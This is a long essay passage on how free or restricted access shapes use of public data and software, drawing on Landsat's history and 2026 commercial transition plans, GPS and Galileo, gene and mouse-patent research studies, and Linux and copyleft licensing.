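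Sales of photographs fell from 134,482 in 1979 to 3,623 in 1989, while sales of tapes tripled to 9,103. Some customers were probably moving to digital data anyway. American revenue rose from $2.2 million to $10 million over the decade, so higher prices did raise money, but not nearly enough. Universities bought more than 25,000 photographs and 270 tapes in 1976, but only about 400 photographs and 380 tapes in 1988, and they paid nearly twice as much. Economists later measured how this change affected research.

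A commercial operator also has little reason to photograph places that nobody has ordered. Between 1984 and 1999 the satellites passed over many scenes without recording them. Lower prices could bring customers back later, but they could not replace the missing images, such as those of a forest in 1988.

### Back to government, and the loss of Landsat 6

By 1990 John Knauss, the head of NOAA, was telling Congress that the commercialisation of Landsat "as had originally been envisioned, is not possible". Landsat had meanwhile gained new supporters. American forces in the Gulf War made maps from Landsat and SPOT data that they could share openly with allies, unlike maps based on secret satellites. Climate researchers had begun to value a twenty-year record from one series of sensors. Some officials also did not want to leave the international market to France.

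The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 returned the programme to the government. NASA and the Defense Department would build Landsat 7, and buyers would pay no more for its images than the cost of filling their orders. EOSAT kept the right to sell recent images from the older satellites, and it still expected to operate Landsat 6.

Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit in September 1993. That left the United States with Landsat 4, which could send down very little data, and Landsat 5, which was designed to last about three years and had been in orbit for nine.

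The loss also increased worries about the cost of Landsat 7. The Defense Department wanted to add a sharper sensor for $400 million, on top of an estimated $880 million for building, launching and running the satellite for five years. NASA decided it could not afford to handle the extra data, and in December 1993 the Defense Department withdrew from the partnership, leaving a contribution of $90 million. NASA did not launch Landsat 7 until 1999. Neither owner had arranged for a spare, so there would have been a gap of more than five years if Landsat 5 had not happened to keep working until 2013.

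Private satellite ventures finally got started at the same time. In January 1993 a start-up called WorldView received a licence for a satellite that could distinguish details 3 metres across. The company had a small, relatively cheap design and planned to sell to the information industry. Other companies soon followed. They concentrated on sharp pictures of particular places, while the government continued to take blurrier pictures of everywhere.

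### What happened when the images became free

In January 2008 Barb Ryan of USGS and Michael Freilich of NASA signed a policy that made Landsat images free. USGS reports that it distributed 53 images a day when it charged for them and 5,775 a day after they became free.

The hundredfold rise in downloads overstates the growth in use, because people take more of a free thing than they need. The larger figure probably also describes a later year, since Normand gives nearly 1 million downloads for 2009, or about 2,700 a day. The policy's timing also helped, because sending a file over the internet costs almost nothing, while copying and posting a tape costs money. However, the official count leaves out copies held by Google and Amazon. The National Academies reported in 2018 that Google Earth was delivering about a billion Landsat images a month.

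The change in how researchers worked is more persuasive than the totals. John Schott, a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, recalled that for years his graduate students each built their work around a single image because they couldn't afford more. At $600 an image, monthly images of one place for twenty years would have cost $144,000. After 2008 the same series was free, and researchers began to study change over time instead of comparing a handful of dates.

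In 2019 USGS reconsidered free access and asked its Landsat advisers about ways to share the cost with users. They recommended against charging for standard images because fees would raise little, cost money to collect, and make other federal agencies pay for data the government already owned.

Europe adopted a similar policy for Copernicus, its Earth-observation programme. The European Space Agency's member states backed free and open access in 2009, a year after the American decision, and the European Union wrote it into a regulation in 2013. Normand counts Landsat's policies and technology among the influences on Copernicus. The timing is consistent with that, though Europe also wanted its companies to build services on the data.

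The two programmes gained from each other's openness. Landsat 8 and Europe's first two Sentinel-2 satellites together passed over a typical place every 2.9 days, more often than either programme did alone, and anyone could combine their images without negotiating a licence. Free data had become close to the norm among the large public programmes producing this kind of image, though companies still charged for sharper ones.

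### The 2026 plan to buy the data from companies

NASA and USGS had planned to follow Landsat 9, launched in 2021, with Landsat Next, a constellation of three satellites that together would revisit each place about every six days. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed replacing the constellation with something cheaper. In *The next Landsat*, Roy, Wulder and colleagues warned that the replacement might be little more than a copy of Landsat 9, with sensors designed nearly thirty years earlier.

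That fear has not come true so far. USGS's *Landsat 10* describes a single government satellite, due for launch in 2031, that keeps the 26 bands and finer detail of the original design. But one satellite will pass over each place only every 18 days, while Landsat 8 and 9 together do so every eight.

Companies may fill in the missing days and eventually supply much more of the data. On 31 August 2026, NASA and USGS presented *Sustainable Land Imaging (SLI) Commercial Transition* (2026) to the industry. They aim to make all or most Landsat products from commercial data by 2035.

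| US fiscal years | Phase | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Demonstration | NASA pays several companies, for less than two years each, to supply data on particular regions |
| 2029–31 | Initial capability | USGS awards contracts of about two years and puts selected maps into regular use |
| 2031 | Assessment | Both agencies judge whether the data are good enough and the business models can last |
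| 2032 onwards | Full operation | Companies supply the basic data and selected maps; USGS distributes them |

The work starts with maps of shallow-water depth, surface-water extent, burned area and burn severity. USGS already has tested methods for making these from Landsat images. For burned areas, the agencies want daily data at a resolution of 1 to 5 metres, compared with Landsat's 30 metres. They would at first use commercial images alongside Landsat's, and would replace Landsat's only after checking the accuracy of the commercial ones. The engineers hope to check every incoming image.

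The basic products (the calibrated images and the measurements of surface reflectance and temperature made from them) will stay free. The agencies promise free access to only "select" maps derived from these measurements, whereas today's policy covers all the Landsat data in the USGS archive.

The case for the plan is reasonable. Commercial satellites can pass over the same place more often than Landsat and record more detail, and a fire crew that needs a map tomorrow can't wait for the next government satellite. Landsat 8 cost NASA $857 million, and a launch failure would have lost the whole satellite, as happened with Landsat 6 in 1993. Buying from several suppliers spreads that risk. NASA's *Sustainable Land Imaging (SLI) Commercial Transition Initiative* also presents the purchases as a way to help American industry grow.

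The best evidence against moving quickly is NASA's *Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (MAAT) Co-Chair's Report* (2025), which found that no combination of providers met all of Landsat's requirements. Commercial satellites lacked equipment to calibrate themselves, so a sensor's gradual loss of sensitivity could be mistaken for a gradual decline in the forest. The data would probably also come from several companies' satellites passing at different times of day, under different light, whereas Landsat measures all its bands at almost the same time. The reviewers thought the problems of merging such data were "not yet well understood" and could not say whether a fully commercial system would meet even the minimum requirements.

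To address part of this, the plan proposes shared calibration standards and an error estimate for every pixel. It lists licences, prices, contract lengths and the legal duty to archive the data among the problems still open. Free distribution makes these harder to solve, because a company that lets the government give its images away loses every other customer for them and will charge the government more.

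The industry also depends on the government more than talk of a market suggests. Payload's *EO CEOs Slam 'Shortsighted and Perilous' Budget Request* reported that the heads of six large firms asked Congress to reject the deep cuts to federal purchases of commercial images proposed in the fiscal 2026 budget. Landsat suffered in the 1980s because its income depended on yearly arguments in Washington, and private ownership did not end those arguments.

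The 2026 plan still differs in important ways from the 1985 arrangement, which gave EOSAT an existing public system and the exclusive right to sell its images to users. Under the new plan, several companies would compete to sell to the government, and users would get the basic data free. The government can now buy from an industry that did not exist in 1985. Landsat 10 is going ahead as a government satellite, while EOSAT's satellites depended on a subsidy that never fully arrived. The agencies also intend to test the commercial data before relying on it.

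How far they intend to go is less clear. An invitation to the August event, circulated by the British trade association BARSC, described the companies' role as complementing continuing government operations, but in their slides at the event, NASA and USGS called replacement products "the desired end state".

The assessment in 2031 may come too late to be a safeguard. If Landsat 10 launches on time, its five-year design life will end in 2036. Landsat 9 took six and a half years from approval to launch, even though it was almost a copy of Landsat 8. If the agencies decided in 2031 that commercial data were not good enough and ordered another satellite, it would launch in about 2037 or 2038. Landsat 10 might well outlast its design life, as Landsat 5 did, but that would mean relying on luck again. NASA's 2025 review considered a cheaper safeguard, which was to build a second instrument and store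 it.

So far the agencies have committed little. In June 2026 NASA added eight companies to the purchasing programme it plans to use for the demonstrations (NASA, 2026). In October it gave the satellite company EarthDaily a $3 million order to compare its own data with Landsat's standards, according to *EarthDaily Secures $3 Million NASA Task Order to Advance Landsat Integration* (Faleti, 2026).

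### Satellite positioning: a free signal and a failed concession

The Global Positioning System (GPS) avoided Landsat's troubles because the US military built it for its own use and was willing to pay for all of it. A receiver works out its position by comparing how long signals from several satellites took to arrive. It sends nothing back, so another billion receivers add nothing to the cost of the satellites.

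In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. Congress wrote free civilian access into law in 1997. The military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, when President Clinton ended the practice and typical errors fell from as much as 100 metres to around 10 or 20. Companies made money from receivers, maps and, later, phone apps without needing to own the satellites.

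The European Union wanted its own system, Galileo, to avoid depending on the American military. It planned for a private consortium to pay about two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, in return for a long concession to run the service and sell premium signals. The companies would have had to compete with GPS, which was free and already in every receiver. They would not accept the risk that too few customers would pay, and the negotiations collapsed in 2007. European governments then agreed to fund the system themselves, committing €3.4 billion through 2013. Galileo began its first services, including a free basic signal, in December 2016.

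Public ownership made Galileo possible but did not make it quick or cheap. Private companies still built the satellites under contract, but the governments took on the risk of having no paying customers, which the companies had refused.

### MethaneSAT: a charity with one satellite

A charity can also pay for a satellite and give away the data, but may not be able to afford a second satellite. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, launched MethaneSAT in March 2024 to measure leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, across whole oil and gas fields. The satellite cost about $88 million. The New Zealand government and donors including the Bezos Earth Fund supported the project, and anyone could use its results for free.

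Controllers lost contact with MethaneSAT on 20 June 2025, about fifteen months into a planned five-year mission, and then found that it had lost power. The group could still publish from the data it had already collected, but had no other satellite to take new measurements. GHGSat, a Canadian company that sells methane measurements, had more than ten satellites in orbit by then. Its satellites are better at finding leaks from individual sites than at measuring total emissions across a region, so they could not simply take over MethaneSAT's work.

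## What free access did to later research: the measurements

Download counts show how many people took a free result, but not what they did with it. Economists have tried to measure follow-on research, the later studies and products that build on a result. To estimate how much restrictions reduced it, they looked for cases in which some material was free, or became free, while similar material stayed restricted.

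### Genes that Celera sequenced first

When Celera published its draft in February 2001, it had sequenced some genes that the public project had not yet reached. Celera did not let users pass the data on, and commercial use required a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. The public project was expected to release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said customers didn't want to wait.

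Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found 1,682 such genes among the 27,882 then known. She counted the papers linking each gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each from 2001 to 2009, compared with 2.1 for 2,851 other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

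This comparison could mislead, because part of the public project first targeted genes already known to matter in medicine, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Celera was more likely to be first to sequence obscure genes, which might have drawn fewer papers even if access had been free. To check this, Williams counted the papers published about each gene from 1970 to 2000. Celera's genes had drawn fewer, and adjusting for that difference narrowed the gap, most of all for later papers.

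| Shortfall for Celera's genes, as a share of the average for all genes | Before allowing for earlier papers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2001–2009 | 40% | 15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 36% | 35% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 33% | 21% |
| Use in a diagnostic test | 38% | 23% |

Earlier papers are an imperfect guide to a gene's promise, so Williams ran two more tests. In the first, she followed each gene over time. Celera's restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, which didn't change how promising the gene was. Allowing for year-to-year changes in research generally, a gene drew 0.11 fewer papers a year while restricted, which is 45% of the average. It was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a tentative link to a trait, a 22% reduction. The number of papers rose in the first year after release and stayed at the higher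 level. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers, the number would have jumped and then fallen.

For the second test, Williams looked only at Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict the year of its release, so the extra delay was close to random. More papers appeared on each group in the year of its release, and the yearly rates soon converged. But knowledge of the later group's links to traits remained about a year behind. The gap was statistically significant in only some years, so the test is better evidence that the restrictions mattered than of how much they mattered.

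Williams summarizes the reduction as 20% to 30%, which is a fair middle figure for her estimates. They run from roughly 15% to 45%, depending on the test and on what she counted. Some researchers may have switched to other genes instead of doing less research, in which case the total loss was smaller.

Any buyer could get a licence from Celera, but the arrangement put people off. A drug company that wanted a licence had to tell Celera its idea, and Celera was developing products of its own. Academic scientists could use the data for free, but one told Williams she wasn't sure whether she was allowed to share it with her own graduate students.

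### Satellite images before and after 1995

Landsat provides a test in another field, though with a price cut instead of free release. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) compares research from two periods. In the first, EOSAT charged $4,400 an image and prohibited sharing. In the second, after 1995, an image cost $2,500 and scientists could share it for free. A typical study used at least six images (two dates for each of three places), and the price of six fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

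Giving the change a single date simplifies it, because EOSAT was still charging the old price for some images in 1997. Nagaraj and colleagues also found that further changes in 1999 and 2001 had their own effects.

The researchers collected about 24,000 Landsat papers published up to 2005, used software to identify the places each one studied, and matched those places to blocks of land about 115 miles across, the area that one image covers. The number of papers stopped growing in the commercial years and rose quickly after 1995. But the web was also spreading and China was publishing far more science, so a before-and-after comparison might credit cheaper images with growth that had other causes.

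To get round this, they used chance differences in coverage. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some places with many usable images and others with few. Cheaper images should help research on well-covered places much more than research on poorly covered ones. Comparing the change in one group with the change in the other is called difference-in-differences. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

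| Invented example: papers a year | Before 1995 | After 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place with many images | 10 | 24 | +14 |
| Place with few images | 5 | 8 | +3 |

The place with few images gained 3 papers a year with little help from the price cut, so 3 is the estimate of general growth. The well-covered place gained 14, and the remaining 11 are the estimated effect of better access. The method compares only changes, so it doesn't matter that the well-covered place had more papers to begin with. But it assumes that both places would have gained the same number of papers without the price cut. If they would have grown by the same percentage instead, the well-covered place would have reached 16 papers a year rather than 13, and the estimated effect would be 8 rather than 11.

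In the real data, papers about well-covered places roughly tripled relative to papers about other places. The base was low, since the average place had only 0.15 papers a year. Papers that later received more than 100 citations rose about sixfold, from a far lower base, so the extra research was not all minor. These figures compare the two groups of places and don't measure the worldwide growth in Landsat research.

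Places with clear skies might have attracted more scientists after 1995 for some unrelated reason, so Nagaraj and colleagues also compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science, matched to places in the same way. The number of Landsat papers still grew disproportionately. Leaving out places in China made little difference to the main result.

Much of the growth came from universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world and from poorer countries. Papers written entirely by newcomers, who had not used Landsat in the commercial years, covered 3,982 places never before studied with it. Papers with at least one experienced author added 1,965. Newcomers wrote more papers, but they were still 15% more likely to add a new place after adjusting for that.

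New Landsat users also tended to work closer to home. Outside the United States, newly studied places were on average 3,196 km from the authors who studied them, compared with an estimated 5,799 km if experienced Landsat users had done the work. Research on these places also covered new subjects, including a freshwater snail that spreads the disease schistosomiasis in China's Sichuan province.

The evidence on newcomers and new places is weaker than that on the number of papers, because most of it only describes what happened after 1995, and science was expanding in many poorer countries anyway. The data also end three years before Landsat images became free, so the study measures the effect of cheaper images that people could share. Free images might have brought in even more researchers with little money.

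### Engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Oncomice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's licence required annual reports on experiments, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories and gave the company a share of revenue from any resulting product. Few universities signed it. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH negotiated agreements that gave academic researchers a free, simple licence with no claim on later products.

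*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the same method as the Landsat study. It counted how often later research cited the papers that first described 2,171 types of mice, each type in its own paper. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. Laboratories could already get these for about what it cost to supply them.

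Citations of the affected mice rose 30% relative to the rest. The increase was 22% in the first few years and 43% later, so the agreements did more than bring forward work that laboratories had already planned. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of subject keywords new to a mouse's literature rose 26%. This is unusual, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), because new keywords normally become rarer as later studies of a mouse go over the same ground.

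The effect differed between the two kinds of mice. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and after the agreement, citations in basic-research journals more than doubled, with no change in applied journals. Laboratories could already get Oncomice from a nonprofit supplier that ignored DuPont's terms, but anyone who used them for applied work risked a legal claim. For these mice, citations rose 57% in applied journals, with no clear change in basic ones. This pattern fits the earlier restrictions on each kind of mouse, though the Cre-lox result rests on only 28 mice.

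These figures come from a draft. The published version (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) also found more newcomers and more varied research. It added that laboratories did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements.

### Gene patents that made little difference

From these results one might expect patents on human genes to have held back research as well. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, tested this and found almost no effect. (Williams is the same economist who studied Celera's genes.)

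Companies sought patents on the genes that looked most valuable, and scientists had been publishing more about those genes than about others long before anyone patented them. A simple comparison therefore misleads in the opposite direction here, by making patents look helpful. Laboratories used 13.6% of patented genes in diagnostic tests, against 6.2% of unpatented ones.

Sampat and Williams therefore looked only at genes that someone had tried to patent. Of 15,524 such genes, 4,858 appeared in a successful application and 10,666 only in unsuccessful ones. The two groups attracted similar numbers of papers and clinical trials both before and after the applications. The data rule out an average effect of patents of more than about 2% on either measure. The estimate for diagnostic tests is less precise but still rules out a fall of more than 17%.

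They checked the result using differences between patent examiners. Some examiners approve far more applications than others, and which examiner an applicant gets is largely a matter of luck. A gene whose application goes to a lenient examiner is therefore more likely to be patented, for reasons unrelated to the gene's value. This method also showed that patents had little effect on papers and trials. For diagnostic tests, the estimate was too imprecise to be much help, since the data were consistent with a fall of up to 42%.

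Celera's restrictions and gene patents both required a company to get a licence before it sold a product, but Sampat and Williams think they differed in who could see the sequence. A US patent applicant has to disclose the sequence it claims, and in the period they studied those sequences went into GenBank and similar free databases whether or not the patent was granted. Celera's contract prohibited redistribution, so its sequences stayed out of the databases that researchers searched every day. Scientists could come across a patented gene by accident, but they had to go to Celera and accept its terms to find one of its genes.

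The mouse study supports this explanation. The University of Utah also held a patent on knock-out mice but never enforced it, and researchers used those mice freely. DuPont's patents stayed in place, but the terms of access to its mice changed.

Other explanations are possible. The gene patents may have been narrower than people feared, so that much research needed no licence, though courts heard too few cases to settle the question. Companies may also have been reasonably good at reaching agreements. The study covers only applications filed after November 2000, when the United States began publishing most unsuccessful ones, so it provides little evidence about the earlier patents on gene fragments that had worried Merck.

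If disclosure is the main reason, abolishing patents could backfire. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down patents on natural gene sequences, partly because it thought they would inhibit innovation. But a company that can't get a patent may keep its data secret or restrict it by contract, as Celera did after largely failing to get patents. For a public project, this suggests that getting data into free databases early matters more than preventing every patent on it.

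### Whether the work would have existed, and how soon

Each of these studies starts with a sequenced gene, an archive of images or a type of mouse that already existed. Better access then led to more use and, in the mouse and Landsat studies, to more varied work by new people. But a company may have done the original work because it hoped to sell access. Laboratories kept making new mice after the NIH agreements, but we can't infer from this whether DuPont would have developed Cre-lox if it had expected to license it to academics for free.

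Williams says she does not judge Celera's entry as a whole. If competition from Celera sped up the sequencing, research on many genes could start earlier, which might outweigh the harm to research on the genes Celera restricted.

Celera restricted 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or some 2,300 gene-years in all. Competition would have offset this if it had made the sequences of 2,300 other genes, fewer than one in ten of the rest, free a year earlier. This rough calculation treats all genes as equally valuable. It also counts each restricted year as a complete loss, although research fell by less than half, so the true threshold is probably lower. Nobody can measure how much time the competition saved, but a net benefit is quite plausible.

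Even so, the restrictions may have slowed research more than was necessary to reward Celera. Williams suggests that a government or charity could have paid the company a lump sum to release its gene sequences at once. Celera would still have had a reason to sequence the genes, and researchers would not have had to wait. But it would have been hard to agree on a price, because the data was going to be free within two years anyway.

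## Licences that keep shared software shared: Linux and its corporate allies

Celera could take the public genome data, combine it with its own and restrict the result, because material in the public domain comes with no conditions. Some software developers avoid this by keeping their copyright and releasing their work under a copyleft licence, as Linux's developers have done since 1992.

### What a copyleft licence requires

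Richard Stallman, an American programmer, wrote the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), in 1989. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) traces his campaign partly to a printer program that he could not improve because Xerox refused to release its source code. Source code is the text programmers write and edit. Computers run a translated version, called a binary, which people can barely read. Linux uses version 2 of the licence, *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (Free Software Foundation, 1991).

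Suppose a firm that makes home routers downloads the Linux kernel, the core part of the operating system that manages memory and controls the hardware. The firm rewrites part of the kernel to save power and sells the router for $80.

The firm has no obligations under the licence until it ships the first router. According to the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL*, it must then supply the source code of its modified kernel with the router, or enclose a written offer to send it to anyone who asks, including competitors, who may use the power-saving code in their own routers. The firm can charge whatever it likes for the router, but it can't charge customers a royalty for copying the kernel or make them sign a confidentiality agreement.

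The firm does not have to send its changes to the Linux developers, and it can keep separate programs that run on top of the kernel proprietary, such as the one customers use to change their password. Version 2 of the licence also lets the firm build a router that won't run altered software, so customers may receive code but be unable to run a modified version on the device they bought. Version 3 barred this for consumer products in 2007, but Linux stayed with version 2.

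If a firm distributes a modified Linux kernel without releasing the source code, anyone who holds copyright in the kernel can sue, but a complaint is often enough. In 2003 Linksys released the modified code from a popular router after Linux developers objected, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a free replacement for the software on routers from many manufacturers.

An online shop might change the same kernel and run it on 10,000 of its own servers. Copying software between one's own machines is not distribution, so the shop can keep its changes secret even though millions of customers use those servers. The GNU Project concedes that this is "hardly 'private' use" and suggests a stricter licence, the Affero GPL, for programs that people use over a network. But keeping changes secret can make extra work for a company. Google ran a heavily altered kernel for years, and its engineers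 had to fit their changes to each new version of Linux.

A permissive licence, such as the one for the Apache web server, requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices in copies. The term "open source" covers software under either sort of licence.

| What the company does | Apache licence | GPL | Affero GPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a device containing a modified program | May keep its changes secret | Must offer the modified source | Must offer the modified source |
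| Runs a modified program as an online service | May keep its changes secret | May keep its changes secret | Must offer the source to the service's users |
| Runs an unmodified program as an online service | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

The GPL also makes it hard for a project's founder to change its licence. If someone else improves the program, the founder needs that person's permission to release the improved version on other terms. More than 15,000 developers had contributed to Linux by 2017, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* (2017). Nobody could realistically collect the permissions needed to make it proprietary.

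### The volunteers, and what Microsoft made of them

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux in 1991. He modelled it on the Unix operating system. Sun, IBM and others sold their own versions of Unix, usually for their own expensive machines, but Linux ran on an ordinary PC. Stallman's group had already written many of the other programs an operating system needs, but it had no working kernel. Torvalds at first forbade anyone to charge for copies of Linux. He switched to the GPL in early 1992, which allowed companies to sell it.

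The Apache web server began as a set of fixes to what was then the most popular program for serving web pages, which came from a laboratory at the University of Illinois. Development of that program stalled in mid-1994. People running websites had been writing their own fixes, and in February 1995 eight of them got together to combine these. Within a year, Apache was the most widely used web server on the internet. The volunteers needed the software for their jobs, and many worked for small internet companies.

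In August 1998 Vinod Valloppillil of Microsoft wrote a confidential memo about open-source projects, later known as *Halloween Document I* (1998). Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, received a copy and published it at the end of October with mocking comments. Microsoft acknowledged that the memo was genuine but called it an engineering study that did not set policy.

Valloppillil considered open-source software a direct, short-term threat to Microsoft's revenue, especially on servers. He did not think Microsoft could beat Linux by casting doubt on its future, and wrote that it had to "target a process rather than a company". He proposed, among other things, extending the simple public protocols that Linux and Apache relied on (the rules by which computers exchange web pages, mail and files) and creating new ones, which would "deny OSS [open-source software] projects entry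 into the market". According to Slashdot's *When Linux Spooked Microsoft*, a second memo described Linux as "a best-of-breed Unix" and raised the question of whether lawsuits could slow it down.

In 2003 SCO, which claimed to own Unix, sued IBM, alleging that it had put Unix code into Linux. IBM fought the case for years, which a group of volunteers could hardly have afforded to do.

Valloppillil also expected volunteers to do well while they had an existing product to imitate and to struggle once they caught up. Linux did not stall, but by then companies were paying many of its developers, so its progress was not a fair test of his prediction about volunteers.

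Copyleft alone doesn't explain Linux's success, since Apache did just as well with a permissive licence. A closer comparison is BSD, a version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, which was more mature than Linux in the early 1990s. Its licence was permissive, and companies including Apple and Sony later built closed products on its code. Linux overtook BSD, but that may be partly because an AT&T subsidiary was suing over BSD from 1992 to 1994, just as Linux was finding its first users. Lerner and Tirole mention another explanation, that BSD split into rival versions partly because it had no single credible leader. Copyleft probably helped Linux, but it's unclear from this history how much.

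### Why IBM paid for software it could not own

In December 2000, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, promised that the company would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year (Wilcox, 2000, *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*). The promise made Linux respectable to large companies. According to Linux Today's *Ch@nnelWeb*, Gerstner noted that Linux was growing twice as fast as Windows NT, Microsoft's server system, and that some people expected it to overtake NT by 2004.

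The billion-dollar figure was less precise than it sounded. Two months later, Webster (2001) in *Australian IT* quoted an IBM regional vice-president as saying that $200 million of it would go on developing Linux applications over four years. Computerworld reported that none of the money was for an IBM version of Linux. IBM wanted to sell the services, servers and other software that the vice-president hoped to "wrap" around Linux.

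Lerner and Tirole explain this with the idea of complements, products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that sells servers or consulting therefore gains when the operating system is free, even though it can't own the operating system. Merck had made a similar calculation when it paid for gene sequences that others could use for free.

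Server makers paid no licence fee for Linux, and the savings could be large. Valloppillil's memo put the retail price of Windows NT Server at $800, while Cobalt, a start-up that paid for work on Linux, aimed to sell a complete small server for about $1,000. If Cobalt had paid the retail price for Windows, it would have had about $200 per server left for hardware, other costs and profit, although server makers could negotiate a lower price with Microsoft.

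Free software also took revenue from a rival. Lerner and Tirole suggest that Sun could gain from anything that weakened Microsoft, and that Oracle might move its databases to Linux to depend less on Sun. A company has the most reason to make a product free when it earns little from that product. IBM sold its own Unix, so backing Linux put some of its revenue at risk, but it had already lost to Microsoft in PC operating systems.

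This does not explain why IBM paid for work that would also benefit Hewlett-Packard and Dell. Lerner and Tirole expected companies to limit such subsidies unless they formed a consortium to share the cost. IBM, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and others set one up in 2000, and it later became part of the Linux Foundation, which now has roughly 1,500 member companies. IBM pledged a second $1 billion in 2013, which Linux Pro Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux* linked to new Linux centres for IBM's Power servers.

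Copyleft probably made the investment safer, because IBM could pay engineers to improve the kernel knowing that Sun could not ship a better, closed version of their work. But the licence doesn't explain all the sharing. In *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, Henkel (2006) studied companies that build Linux into devices and found that they revealed code voluntarily. In his model, two competitors need the same two technologies but care about them to different degrees. Each can improve the technology that matters more to it and benefit from its competitor's work on the other.

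### Servers, phones and the desktop

Linux now dominates almost every kind of computer except the personal one.

| Kind of computer | Share running Linux | Main rival | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website servers | 61.7%, or 92.0% counting the whole Unix family | Windows, 8.2% | July and September 2026 |
| 500 fastest supercomputers | 100% | None | Since November 2017 |
| Phones | 72%, as Android | Apple's iOS, 28% | About December 2025 |
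| Desktops and laptops | 4% | Windows, 71% | About December 2025 |

The website figures come from W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026) and *Usage statistics and market shares of operating systems for websites* (2026), and cover only sites whose operating system W3Techs could identify. Many of the Unix sites that W3Techs does not label as Linux may well run Linux too. Windows ran 32.8% of sites in January 2015, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of operating systems for websites* (2026), and has since lost about three-quarters of that share. The phone and desktop figures are from *Usage share of operating systems*. The fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), China's LineShine, uses Kylin, a Chinese version of Linux.

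In the summer of 2026, people shared a chart showing Linux on more than 10% of desktops in North America. Windows Latest's *Windows and Linux* (2026) traced the rise to automated traffic. The chart counted page views, and many of the AI programs that browse the web run on Linux. In data from the internet company Cloudflare, Linux made up about 16% of the region's desktop traffic, but only 4.7% after Windows Latest filtered out bots.

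Valloppillil had predicted in 1998 that Linux would threaten Microsoft on servers but not on desktops, and his reasons have held up well. A server does a few well-defined jobs, and a specialist looks after it. A company can replace its mail server without its staff noticing. A desktop has to run dozens of programs for people who don't want to manage them.

Volunteers also had less reason to work on the desktop than on the kernel. Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers contribute partly to solve their own problems and partly to impress other programmers, who may later hire them. A clever improvement to the kernel serves both purposes, but programmers get neither benefit from making a settings menu clearer for beginners.

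The PC market was also harder to enter than the server market. Most PCs come with Windows installed, so a buyer who switches to Linux has usually paid for Windows already. Until a 1994 settlement with the US government, Microsoft had contracts under which some manufacturers paid it for every PC they shipped, with or without Windows. Software companies wrote for Windows because most people had it, and people bought Windows to run those programs. On servers, the most important programs, such as web servers and databases, already ran on Unix and were fairly easy to move to Linux.

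Android avoided these obstacles because Google funded it and phone makers preinstalled it. But Google put most of the code above the kernel under the permissive Apache licence, which let phone makers keep their additions closed. Android's 72% share is therefore more a success for Linux than for copyleft.

### What the software is worth

The usual way to value a product is to multiply its price by the number sold, which gives zero for free software. In 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School tried another method in research that the Linux Foundation sponsored. They used one survey of the open-source code inside companies' products and another of the code on companies' websites, The Decoder reported.

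Rewriting all the widely used open-source packages once would cost an estimated $4.15 billion, based on a standard formula that converts lines of code into programmers' time. Multiplying the cost of each package by the number of companies using it gives a total of $8.8 trillion. A package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users counts as $1 million in the first total and $2 billion in the second. The larger total ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on the assumptions, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*.

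The $8.8 trillion estimate is based on the assumption that if open-source software disappeared, every company would write its own replacement. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that most would buy one. The Harvard paper's appendix recalculates the estimate on that basis, with a single firm recreating and selling each package, and gets $177 million. That seems too low, because it is less than a twentieth of what it would cost to write the software once.

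Whitacre also questions the paper's choice of programming languages for its detailed breakdown, which includes Go even though it was not among the ten most used on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that Go accounts for more than $5 trillion of the value to users, over half the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers counted the users of a few packages. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) adds that formulas based on lines of code ignore maintenance.

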